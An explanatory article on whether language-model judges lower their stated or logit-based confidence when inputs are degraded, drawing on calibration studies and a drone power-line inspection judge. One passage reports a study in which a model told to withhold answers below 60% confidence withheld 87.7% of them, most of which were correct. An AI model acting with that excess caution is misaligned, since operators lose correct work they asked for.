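# Whether a language-model judge's stated confidence falls when its inputs are degraded

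## What are a judge's score and its confidence, and what is a degraded input?

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, grade summaries and supply the reward signal when they train another model, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Many judges also return a number for their confidence in the verdict. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), if this number matches the judge's real accuracy, an operator can let efficient models settle the straightforward cases and keep expensive judges or human reviewers for the uncertain ones. That only works if the number drops when the judge has less information, for example because fog covers half of a photograph or a transcript is full of garbled words.

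### One call to a judge

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical judging prompt. It contains an instruction and two answers, labelled (a) and (b). The judge must select the better answer and reply with a short structured record containing its selection, its confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation. For example, if the instruction is to find the remainder when 23 is divided by 4, and answer (a) is 3 while answer (b) is 2, a judge might return (a), 95, and a sentence explaining that 5 times 4 is 20, which leaves 3. The choice of (a) is the verdict, or discrete score, which is one value from a short fixed list. The 95 is the stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence.

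A judge can have more than two possible verdicts. In pointwise judging, the model receives a single item and rates it, for example from 1 to 5. The drone-image judge in *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) works this way and returns a score from 1 to 5, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a written reason. A numeric score is easy to confuse with the confidence, but a score of 1 with a confidence of 0.95 is a firm verdict that the item is bad, while a score of 5 with a confidence of 0.4 is a favorable verdict too uncertain to rely on.

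### Four ways to obtain a confidence

Asking for it is the cheapest way, and it works with any model that outputs text.

A second way reads the confidence from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every candidate. If the verdict is a single token, A or B, the two logits convert into probabilities:

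p(A) = e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B))

With logits of 2 for A and 0 for B, p(A) is 0.88. The confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so for a two-way choice it never falls below 0.5. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) restricts its judges to a one-token A or B and takes the confidence from that token. Confidence is harder to read from longer answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a claim with many possible wordings can have a low probability in each of them. The larger obstacle today is that vendors withhold or limit token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations and for at most five candidate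 tokens, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

Repeating the call needs no such access. The operator sends the same prompt several times, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) above zero, and counts how often the replies agree. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write the result as the share of M replies that match the chosen answer:

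C = (1/M) × (number of replies equal to the chosen answer)

If a judge votes for (a) in eight of ten calls, its confidence in (a) is 0.8. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of calls, M. A judge that gives the same wrong answer on every call will have a confidence of 1.0 in that answer.

Finally, the prompt can offer an option to decline, such as "cannot tell". Choosing it is called abstention, and it gives one bit of information per call, whereas a stated confidence gives a number. Some judges also have a tie option, which differs from abstention because a tie is a verdict that the two answers are equally good. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts a judge as wrong if it returns a tie both times it receives a pair, because every test pair contains one right and one wrong answer.

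### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

A confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the share of answers that turn out correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for a prediction Ŷ, a true answer Y and a confidence P̂,

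P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of answers, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. For example, suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them, and 42 of those are right, so its accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. It states 0.6 for the other 40, and 22 of those are right, so its accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, which many papers print as 14. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, an ECE of 14 could also come from a judge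 whose confidence is too low.

To catch errors, operators also need wrong verdicts to carry lower confidence than correct ones. The usual measure of this is the error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three correct verdicts have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A judge that gives every verdict the same confidence scores exactly 0.5, which is chance level, however good its ECE.

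Papers use "calibration" in different senses. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it for the ranking property that AUROC measures, and calls agreement with observed accuracy the "frequency sense". Guo and colleagues define calibration in the frequency sense, which is the ordinary meaning of the word.

### Three things that can get worse

A degraded input is one that has lost information the judgement needs. Blur, fog, low resolution, missing sentences and transcription errors can all cause this loss. A hard question presented clearly and in full is not a degraded input, nor is a reworded question that keeps all its content. Severity is the strength of the degradation. An experimenter may express it in physical units, such as pixels of resolution, or only as a step on a scale from mild to severe.

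Suppose a model summarises a scanned contract and a judge checks the summary against the scan. If the summary gives the wrong termination date and the scan is clear, the judge should give a low score with high confidence. If the summary is correct but the date is illegible in the judge's copy, only the judge's evidence is degraded. If the summariser guessed the date from a smudged copy but the judge has a clean one, the degraded input has made the summary worse without making the error harder for the judge to detect.

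In practice, both models often receive the same bad scan. In their experiment, Hossain and colleagues corrupt a photograph, have a second model mark the power lines on it, and give the judge the corrupted photograph with those marks on top. The corruption degrades both the marks and the image the judge receives, so if the judge's confidence falls, we can't tell from the fall alone which of the two caused it.

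The accuracy of a verdict is separate from both its score and its confidence. If the marks on a foggy photograph are useless, a score of 1 is accurate, so a judge could become more accurate as conditions worsen simply because the cases clearly deserve low scores. Measuring accuracy requires some independent knowledge of the right score.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of these ideas are older than language-model judges. Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers, where confidence is the probability the network assigns to its chosen class. They compared a 5-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They linked this overconfidence to greater capacity and weaker regularization, but did not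 claim to have shown the cause. They also found that temperature scaling, a simple fix that rescales a network's logits by one number fitted on held-out data, worked surprisingly well.

Degrading inputs in graded steps came from a different line of work. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, from sensor noise to snow and fog, at five levels of severity each. The same level can degrade an image by quite different amounts depending on the kind of corruption. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To make the kinds comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each error rate by a reference network's error rate on the same corruption.

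In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the accuracy and ECE of classifiers on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. As the corruption grew, accuracy fell and ECE rose. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, kept ECE low under mild corruption but not under strong corruption. Averaging the outputs of ten independently trained networks worked better. The result matters for judges because almost all of the evidence on their calibration comes from clean inputs.

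These classifiers give their confidence as an output probability, but Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in text. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's own success rate on that type of problem, and then tested its stated confidence on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence had the larger error, 15.5 against 10.4.

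In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence, without fine-tuning them to do so. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for agreement across ten sampled answers. Both were poorly calibrated on questions built around popular misconceptions, with ECEs of 0.389 and 0.451 respectively. Xiong and colleagues (2023) had less encouraging results. Most of the confidence values that models stated were between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of 5. Over eight datasets, GPT-4 averaged an ECE of 18.0 and an AUROC of 62.7, where chance is 50. GPT-3 averaged an ECE of 52.0 and an AUROC of 51.3.

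The two 2023 papers also differ on whether to ask a model for its confidence or to measure how well its answers agree over repeated calls. Xiong and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 56.4 to 73.0 by replacing stated confidence with agreement over five calls. Much of that gain came from grade-school arithmetic, where AUROC rose from 54.8 to 92.7. Repetition may have looked better in one paper than in the other because arithmetic slips vary between attempts, while a model that has a fact wrong tends to repeat the same error.

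### How judges do on clean inputs

The most direct baseline for judges is Tian, Han and colleagues' test of 14 models on JudgeBench. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so style offers few clues to which is right, and an automatic check against the known solution determines the correct one. They measured confidence by asking the judge for it, by repeating the call ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and, for some models, from token probabilities. The table shows some of their results in percent, with accuracies from the run with stated confidence.

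| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten calls | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

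Tian, Han and colleagues conclude that judges are overconfident, and that their verdicts cluster at the top of the scale more than their accuracy justifies. A confidence cut-off would work for some of these judges but not others. GPT-4.1 placed 38% of its verdicts within ten points of either end of the scale, and 83% of those were right. Mistral-Nemo placed 89% there, and 20% of those were right.

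An accuracy of 20% is oddly low for a two-way choice, where guessing would give 50%. The likely explanation is JudgeBench's scoring rule. Tan and colleagues present each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that always prefers the first answer scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Tian, Han and colleagues do not state how they scored the two orders, but their low figures fit this rule. If they used it, some of the overconfidence is an artefact, because a stated confidence of 90 refers to a single verdict, while the accuracy requires both verdicts to be correct.

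Despite that doubt, judges that differ greatly in skill seem to state much the same confidence. Average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE when confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, and is lower otherwise. That sum is between 82 and 95 for 13 of the 14 judges, though their accuracies range from 20 to 77. For the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sum is 70. By the same arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 agree with themselves 98 or 99% of the time over ten calls, so repeating the question to these judges gives almost no information, and their self-agreement is less well calibrated than the confidence they state when asked.

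JudgeBench is deliberately hard, and judges do better on an easier task. Hsiao tested ten proprietary models, the latest from early 2026, on 2,700 cases where the judge decides whether a source supports a piece of text. With a plain prompt, all ten had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on true and on false cases) of 81 to 83%, and their calibration errors ranged from 8.0 to 17.7%. The newer five were hardly better calibrated than the older five, with an average error of about 11% in both groups. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests 15 models on 200 questions that don't involve judging, likewise finds that newer models are not always better calibrated. It also finds that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated one.

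In Hsiao's test, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the age of the model. Hsiao added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. The average error fell to about 7% for the older models and 8% for the newer ones, and nearly all the improvement came from the warning.

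## How far should confidence fall when the evidence gets worse?

Confidence should equal the probability that the verdict is correct, given the evidence the judge saw. If blur cuts a judge's accuracy from 84% to 69%, its average confidence should drop from 0.84 to 0.69. A smaller drop leaves the judge overconfident on blurred images, and a larger one leaves it underconfident. Perception researchers call an imaginary judge that meets this standard exactly an "ideal observer".

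### A worked example

Suppose an item is equally likely to be good or bad, and the judge gets a single reading, x, of its quality. Readings average +1 for good items and −1 for bad ones. In both cases they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means a worse input.

The best rule is to say "good" when x is above zero and "bad" when it is below. A verdict on a good item is wrong only if noise moves the reading from +1 to below zero, a distance of 1/σ standard deviations. Accuracy is therefore Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.84 at σ = 1 and 0.69 at σ = 2.

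To get the confidence, compare how likely the reading would be under each of the two cases. Because good and bad items are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of "good" as the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log [ e^(−(x−1)²/2σ²) / e^(−(x+1)²/2σ²) ] = [ (x+1)² − (x−1)² ] / 2σ² = 2x/σ²

The probability that the verdict is right depends on the size of the log-odds:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|/σ²))

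At σ = 1, a reading of 2 gives log-odds of 4, or a confidence of 0.98. Doubling the noise to σ = 2 divides the log-odds for the same reading by four, to 1, and lowers the confidence to 0.73.

If an observer knows σ, it is perfectly calibrated, so its mean confidence equals its accuracy, which is 0.84 on the clean input and 0.69 on the noisy one.

### When the observer doesn't notice the change

Now suppose σ has risen to 2 but the observer still assumes it is 1. Its verdicts are the same as before, because the sign of x decides them, so its accuracy is still 0.69. But its mean confidence is about 0.885, higher than on clean inputs.

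Noise raises confidence here because it pushes readings away from zero in both directions, and the observer takes any large reading as strong evidence. The share of readings further than 2 from zero rises from 16% at σ = 1 to 38% at σ = 2. The observer gives all of these a confidence of at least 0.98, but at σ = 2 only 82% of them have the correct sign.

Some kinds of degradation weaken the signal instead of adding noise, as fog does when it reduces contrast. In the example, this moves the two averages closer together, to +0.5 and −0.5, with σ still at 1. Accuracy is again 0.69, but an observer who keeps using the clean formula now has a mean confidence of 0.80.

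| Input | Accuracy | Mean confidence, observer knows of the change | Mean confidence, observer assumes a clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (averages ±1, σ = 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weaker signal (averages ±0.5, σ = 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| More noise (averages ±1, σ = 2) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.885 |
| Much more noise (averages ±1, σ = 4) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

An observer that ignores the degradation can still show a small fall in confidence. If a judge's confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.80 in fog, that doesn't prove the judge allowed for the fog. The drop is also much too small. This is under-reaction, where confidence falls by less than accuracy does.

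### People and image classifiers

Real observers make this mistake. Zylberberg, Roelfsema and Sigman (2014), in *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions*, showed people 60 short lines and asked them to judge whether the lines leaned clockwise or anticlockwise on average and to rate their confidence as high or low. When the tilts of individual lines varied more widely around the same average, people were less accurate but more confident, especially when the average was close to vertical. The effect remained in a second experiment that used a continuous confidence scale and gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

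People were not completely blind to the variation. Zylberberg and colleagues modelled the noise level behind a person's confidence as a mixture of the true level and the average level across the experiment:

σ(assumed) = w × σ(true) + (1 − w) × σ(average)

A weight w of 1 describes the ideal observer, and a weight of 0 describes one who uses the same σ at every noise level. The six participants had weights between 0.57 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.74. In the worked example, if noise levels of 1 and 2 are equally common, an observer with a weight of 0.74 would assume levels of 1.13 and 1.87. Its mean confidence would fall by 10 points, from 0.81 to 0.71, when it should fall by 15 to match the drop in accuracy from 0.84 to 0.69.

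Telling people how hard a task is may not help them much in adjusting their confidence. *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) compared two accounts of human confidence. In one, people work out the probability of being right. In the other, they go by the raw strength of the evidence, so the same strength produces the same confidence whatever the difficulty. The accounts make different predictions because the same strength of evidence makes a correct answer more likely in an easy condition than in a hard one. In the paper's illustration, the odds are 7.4 to 1 in the easy condition and only 1.6 to 1 in the hard one. Across three experiments, including one that announced the difficulty and one that held it constant for 120 trials at a time, people kept their confidence thresholds at nearly the same strength of evidence.

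Studies of people have found errors in both directions. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019), average confidence did not change with the variability of the evidence, even though a scoring rule rewarded accurate confidence. *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* (2017) reports that variable evidence lowered confidence more than the drop in performance justified. A test of judges should therefore be able to detect both under-reaction and over-reaction.

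The mechanism in the worked example also occurs in artificial networks. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, trained three types of image classifier to judge orientation. They then raised the contrast and variability of the images together, keeping accuracy at about 70%. Confidence rose in all three types. The values in the output layer had spread out, so more of them were extreme. The effect remained after temperature scaling. These networks are much simpler than a language-model judge, but they show that the error can occur without any specifically human trait.

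### What the standard asks of a judge

Only a loss of relevant information should lower confidence. In the example, recording x in units ten times smaller multiplies the reading, both averages and σ by ten but leaves the log-odds unchanged. Likewise, a judge's confidence should not change if someone saves a photograph in another format without loss, rewords a summary without changing its content, or blurs the sky in a picture where only the power lines matter. The benchmark ConfProBench relies on this principle when it rewords reasoning steps and checks whether a judge's confidence stays the same.

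A rewording that preserves all the information would not affect an ideal observer, but it may make a real judge less accurate. If it does, a calibrated judge's confidence should fall too, since an operator needs to know how often this particular judge is right. A change in confidence after such a rewording is therefore a fault only if accuracy has stayed the same, which can't be determined from a test that records confidence alone.

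A bad item seen clearly still deserves a confident verdict, like the wrong termination date on a clear scan. At σ = 1, a reading of −3 has log-odds of −6, so "bad" is right with a probability above 0.99. Sometimes confidence should even rise as the input gets worse. Suppose the noise doubles, but the same conditions also ruin most of the work, so that 90% of the items are now bad. The log-odds gain a term for this starting rate:

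log-odds = 2x/σ² + log(0.1/0.9)

An observer who knows the new rate says "bad" unless the reading is above 4.4. Their accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.84 on clean inputs, so their mean confidence should also rise to 0.90, even though the evidence about each item is worse.

So a fall in confidence is not good in itself. If a judge states 0.5 for every foggy image but 69% of its verdicts are right, it is underconfident and sends an operator many correct verdicts to check. Stating 0.69 every time would fix the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.5. The ideal observer's confidence also averages 0.69, but it is close to 0.5 when the reading is near zero and much higher when the reading is far from zero.

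### Do a model's answer logits behave this way?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested language models against a theory from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. Like the worked example, the theory defines confidence as the probability of being correct given a noisy internal reading. The researchers used the difference between the logits of the two possible answers as a candidate for that reading. The sign of the difference gives the model's answer, and its size measures how strongly the model favors that answer. They did not ask the models how confident they were.

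Their main model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small vision-language model with public weights. The researchers had it choose which of two noisy patches had more contrast and which of two circles was larger, and classify a shape as more angular or more round. The comparisons ranged from nearly equal to obvious. A model gives identical logits for identical images, so the researchers made many images at each difficulty level, varying irrelevant details such as the exact position of a circle.

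The theory predicts four patterns, which they call signatures:

1. The model should choose an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. The logit difference should rise steadily with that evidence.
3. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference should be right more often.
4. As the task gets easier, the logit difference should grow on right answers and shrink on wrong ones. An easy image gives a wrong answer only when noise carries the reading just past zero, so the error should come with low confidence. On a graph, the two lines start close together and spread apart, which gives the pattern its name, the folded X.

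Qwen showed all four in each visual task. In the contrast task, the size of the logit difference predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the strength of the evidence in the image. The size of the logit difference was still a strong predictor among images of similar difficulty. As the evidence got stronger, the logit difference rose on right answers (slope +8.08) and fell on wrong ones (slope −1.11). In the circle-size task, the slopes were +7.21 and −3.70.

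The folded X also appeared in a memory task, in which Qwen compared the populations of the two cities in each of 50,000 pairs. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the true population ratio predicted its choices poorly, but the slopes were still +0.30 for right answers and −0.15 for wrong ones. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3 also showed the folded X in the tasks the researchers analysed for them, except that the line for wrong answers was flat when Gemma 3 judged contrast.

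Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Qwen could act on this signal by showing the model its own answers to the contrast task and telling it to withhold any with less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of them. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the full set. On 91.6% of trials, Qwen made the same choice as a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences, though two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers would agree on about 78% of trials.

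Kumaran and colleagues describe this policy as near-optimal, which fairly describes how it ranked the answers. But it was far too cautious as a response to the instruction. Of the withheld answers, 91.2% were correct, and an observer applying a 60% rule would have kept most of them. The researchers had settled on 60% by trial and error, because stricter prompts made Qwen withhold nearly everything and looser ones almost nothing. An operator could use such a signal to pick out the safest verdicts, but should not expect a threshold written in the prompt to work as a probability.

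### Blurred scenes

Most of these tasks vary the strength of the evidence without degrading the input. For example, two circles of nearly equal size are hard to compare even in a clear image. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to testing degraded inputs by blurring scenes from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn pictures of simple objects. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 had to say whether a described object was present, or whether two groups of objects were equal in number. For Qwen, the analysis covers only questions whose true answer was yes, because the model was strongly biased towards saying yes.

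The logit difference still carried information about which answers were right. Adding it to the amount of blur raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. The difference grew as the images became sharper when the answer was right, but stayed roughly flat or grew slightly when it was wrong, so the full folded X did not appear. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the theory, because it makes no firm prediction unless we know how blur changes the model's internal evidence in such a task, and nobody does.

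The folded X may also be the wrong thing to expect when the degradation is visible. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver in heavy rain who has to tell whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver has an impression of the color but can also see that the rain is hindering the view. If observers can tell how good their view is, ideal confidence is lower in poor conditions for both right and wrong verdicts. In the worked example, when σ goes from 1 to 2, the mean confidence of the observer who knows σ drops from 0.866 to 0.712 on right verdicts and from 0.709 to 0.645 on wrong ones. A judge that can see fog in a photograph should follow the same pattern, but the CLEVR results for wrong answers don't clearly match it either.

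The perceptual tasks can't show whether a model allows for noise. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the tasks' stimuli vary the strength and reliability of the evidence together. In the example, a model that uses 2x/σ² and one that always uses 2x would both pass the four tests. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the noise while holding the strength fixed and checks whether a logit difference of a given size still goes with the same accuracy.

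Other experiments confirm that degradation at least affects the logits. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models an image and a text that supported different answers. When they blurred the image or replaced some of the words in the text, the log-odds shifted smoothly towards the intact source. An ideal observer would add the log-odds from independent sources. That sum explained 48 to 72% of the variation in the models' log-odds, and giving each source its own weight raised the figure to 69 to 86%. But neither answer counted as correct, so the experiment measured which source the models preferred, not how accurate they were.

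Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, ran a similar test but with known correct answers. The four open models they tested gave both sources less weight than the ideal observer would. Accuracy fell from above 92% on clean inputs to 41–60% under blur, tight cropping and misleading documents, and the ECE under those conditions was 0.156–0.303. In both papers, the ideal weights apply to the model's own log-odds for each source alone. A model could therefore combine its sources perfectly and still be overconfident if those log-odds were too large.

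All these language-model experiments measure confidence from logits, and stated confidence may behave differently. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) compared people with GPT-4 on 60 questions, each asked in two-choice, four-choice and open formats. People were generally more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. GPT-4 showed a weaker difference, which depended on the format. Kumaran and colleagues treat stated confidence as a signal separate from the logits. Kumaran argues elsewhere that it has more to do with readiness to commit to an answer than with whether the answer is correct.

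## What happened when a judge of drone images was shown fog, rain and snow?

In April 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a test of the confidence that a judge states, rather than the confidence in its logits. Their judge scored how well another model had marked the power lines in drone photographs. They added fog, rain, snow, shadow or sun flare to the photographs, and each of these lowered both the judge's score and its stated confidence. The confidence dropped by about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 in fog, and by 0.05 to 0.15 in the other four conditions. They consider this an appropriate response, but they did not measure whether the judge's scores were correct, so the drops can't show whether the confidence fell far enough.

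### A watchdog for drones

Inspection drones carry small vision models that mark the power lines in each video frame. Such a model can fail in bad weather without anyone noticing, because nobody has a correct answer to compare its marks with. Hossain and colleagues propose that the drone send each marked frame to a ground station, where a larger model checks the marks and gives a score, a confidence and a written reason. The safety system acts on the score and the confidence, and the written reason lets people trace a decision afterwards.

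The marks came from a U-Net, a compact network that labels every pixel of an image as power line or background. Hossain and colleagues trained it on clean photographs from TTPLA, a public collection of about 1,100 aerial images. The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It received each photograph with the U-Net's marks drawn on top (the overlay) and rated the marks from 1 to 5, stating its confidence and a reason. The prompt and settings stayed the same throughout.

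Hossain and colleagues simulated the bad weather with Albumentations, a software library of image effects, applying each of the five corruptions at three levels of severity. They corrupted each photograph before the U-Net processed it, so the U-Net's marks could also get worse. The test set seems to have contained 217 images. Every agreement rate in the paper corresponds to a whole number of images out of 217, which is also the size of the TTPLA test set in *PLGAN* (2022), an earlier power-line study.

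### The same image five times

A watchdog that changes its mind about the same picture is of little use, so Hossain and colleagues ran every judgement five times. Their score agreement is the share of images that received the same score in all five runs:

A_s = (1/N) × (number of images whose highest and lowest scores are equal)

Here N is the number of images. Confidence agreement works the same way, with a tolerance of one millionth.

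On clean images, the five confidences matched for 70% of images and the five scores for 81%. In fog, the confidences matched for 33% of images and the scores for 91%. The confidences matched for 61% of images with sun flare, 59% with rain, 54% with shadow and 44% with snow. In those four conditions, the scores matched for between 79% and 83% of images.

Hossain and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the steadier scores in fog. The U-Net often finds few or no power lines there, so the overlay is almost bare and the judge gives it the same low score each time. A clean photograph has several marked lines, some of them faint, so its score can vary more. They extend the explanation to snow, but it doesn't fit the results, because score agreement in snow was slightly lower than on clean images.

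Confidences are less likely than scores to match exactly across the five runs, because a score has only five possible values and a confidence has many more. This may explain why agreement on clean images was 70% for confidence and 81% for the score. It doesn't explain the change in fog, where the confidences also moved further apart, with their average standard deviation over the five runs rising from 0.009 on clean images to 0.088.

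In fog, GPT-4o's judgments agreed more across repeated calls, but its stated confidence fell steeply. If agreement is also treated as a measure of confidence, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so at most one can have moved in the same direction as GPT-4o's accuracy.

### How far the score and the confidence fell

To measure sensitivity, Hossain and colleagues subtracted each corrupted image's score from the score of its clean version and averaged the differences:

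Δs = (1/N) × Σ (score on clean image i − score on corrupted image i)

The confidence drop, Δc, uses the same formula. The study also reports an effect size, d_z, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops across images. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure. A value of 1 means the average drop is as large as the typical variation in drops between images.

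The table gives the results for severity levels 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Corruption | Score drop (points) | Confidence drop | d_z, score | d_z, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 3.12, 3.14, 3.12 | 0.736, 0.741, 0.732 | 3.43, 3.31, 3.39 | 3.45, 3.51, 3.42 |
| Snow | 0.70, 0.85, 0.96 | 0.101, 0.130, 0.147 | 0.72, 0.83, 0.96 | 0.49, 0.59, 0.65 |
| Rain | 0.47, 0.58, 0.81 | 0.052, 0.067, 0.109 | 0.56, 0.76, 0.93 | 0.35, 0.56, 0.65 |
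| Shadow | 0.63, 0.58, 0.56 | 0.071, 0.063, 0.056 | 0.85, 0.67, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.39 |
| Sun flare | 0.48, 0.56, 0.51 | 0.054, 0.067, 0.056 | 0.59, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.46, 0.43 |

Hossain and colleagues describe averaging over repeated runs, but all fifteen score drops equal a whole number divided by 217, which suggests that the table comes from a single run. With this many images, using a single run should make little difference to the averages.

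They conclude that outside fog the confidence is "systematically more conservative" than the score. They cite severe snow, which lowered the confidence by no more than 0.147 and the score by nearly 1. But the two are on different scales: the score can fall by four points, from 5 to 1, and the confidence by only one. Dividing the score drops by 4 makes them comparable. Severe snow then lowered the score by 0.24 and the confidence by 0.15, and severe rain lowered them by 0.20 and 0.11. In fog the drops were almost equal, at about 0.78 and 0.74. The confidence still fell less than the score in snow, but the score drop was 1.6 times as large, not nearly seven times as in the raw numbers.

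The effect sizes, which don't depend on the units, are consistent with this. In severe snow, d_z was 0.96 for the score and 0.65 for the confidence. In fog, it was slightly higher for the confidence than for the score. A low d_z can reflect wide variation in how images reacted as well as a small average change.

Dividing by 4 assumes that the judge uses the whole of both scales, which models often don't do. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts and gave a confidence with every score, and more than four-fifths of those confidences were between 0.70 and 0.95. A drop of 0.15 would be more than half of such a narrow band, but in fog GPT-4o's confidence varied more widely than that. If we take the largest drop in fog as the full range of each output, severe snow lowered the score by 31% of its range and the confidence by 20% of its range, so the confidence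 still moved less.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

A conservative judge could be one that changes its estimates too little in response to evidence, which is how psychologists use the word. In an experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag held 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another held 300 red and 700 blue. Someone drew 12 chips, with replacement, from one of the bags and got 8 red and 4 blue. Most people raised the probability that it was the mostly red bag from 0.5 to about 0.7, but the correct answer is 0.97.

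"Conservative" can also mean erring on the side of doubt. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Audit After Segmentation*. They had several models check masks, the regions that a vision model marks as belonging to an object. They call one model, Ming-Flash-Omni, "overly conservative" because it often rejected masks, including perfect ones.

"Conservative" can mean slow to change or erring towards doubt, and these meanings conflict when a confident judge's evidence gets worse, because the first implies keeping most of its confidence and the second implies losing it. Outside fog, GPT-4o's confidence was conservative only in being slow to change. Its score fell further, so the score was the output that erred more towards doubt. Hossain and colleagues also call GPT-4o a "cautious evaluator", meaning that it errs towards doubt, which fits their results for fog better than those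 for rain or shadow.

### Is restraint good in a watchdog?

Hossain and colleagues argue that the judge's confidence can stay fairly steady until visibility is really bad, because the operator can already see from the score that the marks have got worse. This makes practical sense, since an alarm that went off in every shower would give people a great many frames to check, and they might start to ignore it. Rain and shadow also leave much of a power line visible, so the judge may still be able to tell good marks from bad ones.

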